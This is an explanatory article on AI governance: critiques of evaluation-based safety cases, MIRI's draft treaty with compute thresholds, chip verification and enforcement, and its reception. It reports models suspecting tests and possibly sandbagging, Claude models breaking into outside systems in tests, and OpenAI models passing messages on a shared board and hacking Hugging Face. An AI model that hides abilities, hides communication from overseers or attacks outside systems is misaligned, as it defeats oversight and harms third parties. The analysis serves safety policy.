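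Barnett and Thiergart admitted they had no adequate alternative. They recommended that outside auditors get the same access to models as the developers, and that developers protect models against theft, dishonest employees and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They also wanted developers to watch for signs of misalignment and to set limits far below the point of danger. If a model crossed a limit, its developer would stop until it had a principled argument for safety. They expected strong commercial and political pressure at that point to accept a quick fix or dismiss the result as unreliable.

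### The case for relying on tests

Developers who rely on evaluations usually argue that a model is unlikely to be of much help to an attacker because expert testers, with better access and tools than any likely attacker, could not get it to show the skills an attack requires. This reasoning forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Developers do not claim that a test can prove a system harmless under all conditions. To allow for progress, they set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level of capability and repeat the tests as the model improves. Anthropic's first safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework both relied explicitly on such a safety buffer.

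Society accepts such evidence for drugs, which regulators approve based on trials that cannot rule out every rare side effect and then monitor for problems. Evaluations also provide facts that governments and companies can agree on, and without them any decision to restrict AI would rest more heavily on theory. Barnett and Thiergart accepted much of this. They wanted testing to continue and thought a bad result could build support for restrictions, but they objected to treating a good result as sufficient.

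The comparison with drugs holds fairly well for misuse but is weaker for autonomous AI, because a drug cannot recognize that it is in a trial. The newer Claude models in the UK AI Security Institute's replays could evidently suspect that they were being tested. That ability is a precondition for sandbagging, but it does not show that the models hid abilities or behaved well because they suspected a test.

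Barnett and Thiergart had worried about models that behave better in tests than in real use. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests may have done the opposite, behaving worse because they thought nothing real was at stake. That explanation is less certain because, in the Institute's replays, telling the model that its target was real did not make it attack less.

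More tests of the same kind may not settle such questions. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a general version of this point about AI systems that assess people, for example in hiring. If two explanations predict the same observations, more of those observations can't show which is right. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers used poor tools or that the model held back. Testers need a different kind of evidence to tell these apart, such as results from a run with better tools or from examining the model's internal workings.

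Mukundan and colleagues also want institutions to state their assumptions and submit them to independent review, but they propose milder consequences than Barnett and Thiergart do. An institution that cannot support a claim about a person would have to narrow its use of the system, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider its decisions. These remedies suit hiring, where an employer can reopen a rejected application. They could also suit a model that is dangerous only if people misuse it, because the developer can restrict access. They would offer little protection against a system that had already escaped its developer's control, which is the risk that best justifies a rule halting development.

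The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is more modest than either proposal. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about a system before releasing it, including its weights and training data. The department would evaluate the system for dangers such as loss of control and scheming, and within 360 days would have to recommend a permanent form of federal oversight to Congress. Hawley's office presented the bill as a way to bring transparency to risks that were growing "unchecked and underreported."

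A member of Barnett's team, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), strongly supported the bill. The writer valued it mainly for giving the government information and technical expertise that it could use later. Tests can serve that purpose without proving a system safe. The writer's main criticisms were that the bill did not address AI development in other countries and did not require disclosure before training or internal use. On Barnett and Thiergart's account, the lack of early disclosure matters more, because a misaligned system could do damage before the government had examined it.

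## Plans to halt the development of superintelligence

Barnett has urged people in AI safety to turn their efforts to stopping the growth of AI capabilities. He made the case in a short post, under the name peterbarnett, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The post is undated, but its place in a list of his writing suggests it is from December 2024 or earlier.

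He thought the situation was already very dangerous, and that nobody had a plan to improve it while capabilities kept growing at the same rate. In his view, people had avoided saying so mainly because they deferred to high-status figures who did not want to seem extreme. He did not think supporters of a halt needed a complete plan first, since a halt would give the world time to work out what to do. He predicted that they would later wish they had changed course sooner.

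### Ways to check that others have stopped

A country that stops developing AI will want to know that its rivals have stopped too. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Barnett, Akash Wasil and others compared ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and unauthorized data centers. Several of these methods reappear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement that Barnett wrote with three others.

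Satellites can find the largest data centers. A site with more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, covers a large area, needs its own electrical substations and gives off a lot of heat. A government trying to hide one could bury the power lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. Putting the chips in a converted aluminum smelter might work better, because a smelter already has a reason to use that much electricity. Inspectors would therefore have to visit smelters too. Satellites are of little use for finding a cluster of a few hundred chips.

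Sales records can reveal smaller clusters, because only a few companies make AI chips and investigators can compare what those companies sold with what the buyers declared. This method fails when chips are smuggled, and Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Chips could also report their location if manufacturers changed the chips' built-in software, or firmware. But owners could refuse the update, and a capable state could probably break the security of current chips, so location reporting would work mainly against private offenders. The methods work better together, since a hidden data center still needs chips, electricity and workers who might talk.

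Barnett and Wasil also contributed to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies on export controls and on agreements about nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. Nuclear agreements let international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities, but North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

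### Four paths for governments

In May 2025 Barnett and Scher set out a broader strategy in their research agenda. They sorted about 400 questions by four ways governments might respond to approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms human experts at all cognitive tasks.

Barnett and Scher favored building an "off switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. Governments would build it before deciding whether to use it. They hoped it would lead to a worldwide halt to developing and deploying the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades. The United States might pause alone at first if its lead over China gave it enough time to negotiate.

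A second scenario is a US national project, in which the government would race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development in other countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described versions of this idea. To succeed, the United States would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war and turn its technical advantage into stable international control. It would also have to keep control of the AI itself, which Barnett and Scher thought extremely unlikely with current methods.

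In the "light-touch" scenario, which is closest to the present, companies compete under little regulation. Barnett and Scher expected foreign states to steal the companies' models, and doubted that governments would leave such an important military technology in private hands for long. Some supporters of light regulation would invest heavily in defenses against misuse. Barnett and Scher replied that some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

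States might also hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It requires little cooperation, but each state must be able to notice a dangerous project and disrupt it before its owner gains a decisive advantage. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments spy on the project and damage it. These conditions may hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but could fail if training came to need far fewer.

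Barnett and Scher rated the danger in each scenario as follows. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

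These ratings are the authors' judgments. They appear to assume that governments have already established a halt, since the agenda lists the difficulty of establishing one separately, as a drawback. The case for building an off switch depends less on that assumption. A government that doubts AI will escape human control could still want to be able to stop a terrorist group's project, and building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it.

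### The draft agreement of November 2025

The agreement shows what a halt might look like in law. Barnett, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta are listed as equal contributors. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and both would have to agree before it could act. A technical body would manage the details. An earlier version relied on a strong central authority, but this one leaves most of the checking to the two governments and their intelligence services.

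The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

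Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. For that reason, they chose a low limit on training compute, as MIRI also explained in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2024 Senate framework. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had already exceeded this limit.

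Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The threshold is based partly on how long an unregistered cluster would take to reach the training limits.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision now common in training. In practice a well-run cluster achieves perhaps half of that, or 10¹⁵ per chip. Sixteen chips therefore perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and need roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. The same calculation for larger clusters shows why the authors would start with the biggest:

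| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

The schedule conflicts with the draft's legal text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. The authors admit clusters below 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

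A cheat could also link several small clusters over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days if linking them did not slow them down. This would be illegal because the agreement counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. A member of the team addressed this problem in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

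One critic thought the 16-chip limit was too strict, calculating that a cluster of that size would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time. The team replied that the agreement's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, hundreds of times below those runs. Another commenter raised the possibility that 10²⁰ FLOP could be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can do that much computation in little more than a day, and inspectors could not prevent it, so the plan works only if dangerous training requires far more.

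### Checking how chips are used

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The coalition would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data center and would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from inference, which is running a finished model. Training requires chips to exchange much more data, so slow cables between them could allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of an operator's declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that could monitor themselves securely enough to replace inspectors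 were probably two to five years away.

Checking that a finished model isn't doing dangerous work, such as research on better AI, is much harder. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make this harder to assume. If current models can do substantial AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues acknowledged would be far more intrusive.

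### Restricting research

Better algorithms would weaken the agreement's limits on computation, as MIRI had warned about the Senate framework. After a little over four years of the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cited, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²², and an unregistered cluster could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

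The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To enforce the rules, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. The authors estimated that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential.

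They said they disliked restricting research but saw no alternative. Precedents include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and a center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. When a commenter asked how to draw the boundary of the ban, a team member replied that they had no good answers yet.

The same powers could help a government persecute its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the current race was more dangerous, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They proposed narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but doubts about either point weaken the case for monitoring scientists.

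### Enforcement

Members that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order. But the Council could issue that order only by consensus. As long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its territory. The other would have to rely on spies, satellites and the whistleblowers to whom the agreement promises asylum.

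Penalties would begin with trade restrictions and other sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could use cyberattacks or military force against it, even in a country outside the agreement. The member would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The paper argued that stating this power openly would deter violations and make abuse harder.

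A country could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. One commenter doubted that any superpower would agree to give up so much. A team member answered that the agreement was premised on leaders already fearing superintelligence, and that countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips or risk sabotage. The member added that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate them.

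### How the halt would end

Barnett had written that a halt could come before a full plan, and critics of the agreement have objected to this. Some of them support a rival proposal, often called "controlled takeoff," in which governments would slow AI development but keep building more capable systems, as long as people could control them. Those systems would help with alignment research. Supporters of the proposal say the MIRI team has no comparable way to end a halt, and that banning AI research would slow alignment research as well. One reported that similar agreements often collapsed in war games, which is a reason to quickly use whatever time a halt provides.

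The agreement's conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. The technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations and other approved purposes. A defender of the plan argued that researchers who needed more computation could apply for it, and that an international body could approve further development once someone made a credible case that it was safe.

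This answers the complaint that a halt would have no exit, but not the concern about speed. Researchers who work only with weaker systems may learn little about the problems of stronger ones. Scher and colleagues replied that early human-level AI might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that a more capable AI might be too dangerous to use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI can be both capable enough to help and weak enough to control.

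Critics also worry that if chips and ideas accumulated during a pause of, say, 30 years, developers could make a sudden jump in capability when the limits ended, leaving little time to notice problems. Defenders reply that governments able to maintain a halt could also raise the limits gradually. The agreement would reduce the buildup by restricting research and allowing the Council to cap chip production. But a gradual restart depends on the coalition surviving until then. If it collapsed, its former members might race to develop AI with the chips and ideas they had accumulated.

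### Political will and reception in 2026

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when they wrote it. They warned that more capable AI or new methods of development could make it inadequate, and they acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They therefore described a gradual route, starting with joint US–Chinese declarations and secure communication channels, then advance notice of major training runs, and finally binding limits.

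MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the same numerical limits and route. On political will, it said that many policies look impossible until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly makes them possible. This is true of some policies, but it gives no reason to expect that a halt will become possible in time. Scher and colleagues have also published the agreement in the proceedings of IASEAI, an association for AI safety and ethics.

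Preparing to slow down has gained support inside the AI companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomed a letter in which staff of leading companies called for the ability to control the pace of AI development. The signatories distinguished between preparing for an intervention and demanding one immediately, much as Barnett and Scher had separated the off switch from the halt. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argued that restraint matters because safety research takes time.

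According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months trained models that could in effect leave one another messages on a shared board. The company discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The incident intensified this debate, and Mowshowitz reported that many people had become far more alarmed.

These developments support the off switch more than the agreement itself. Someone who signed the letter could still oppose the 10²⁴ limit, which between 50 and 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025.
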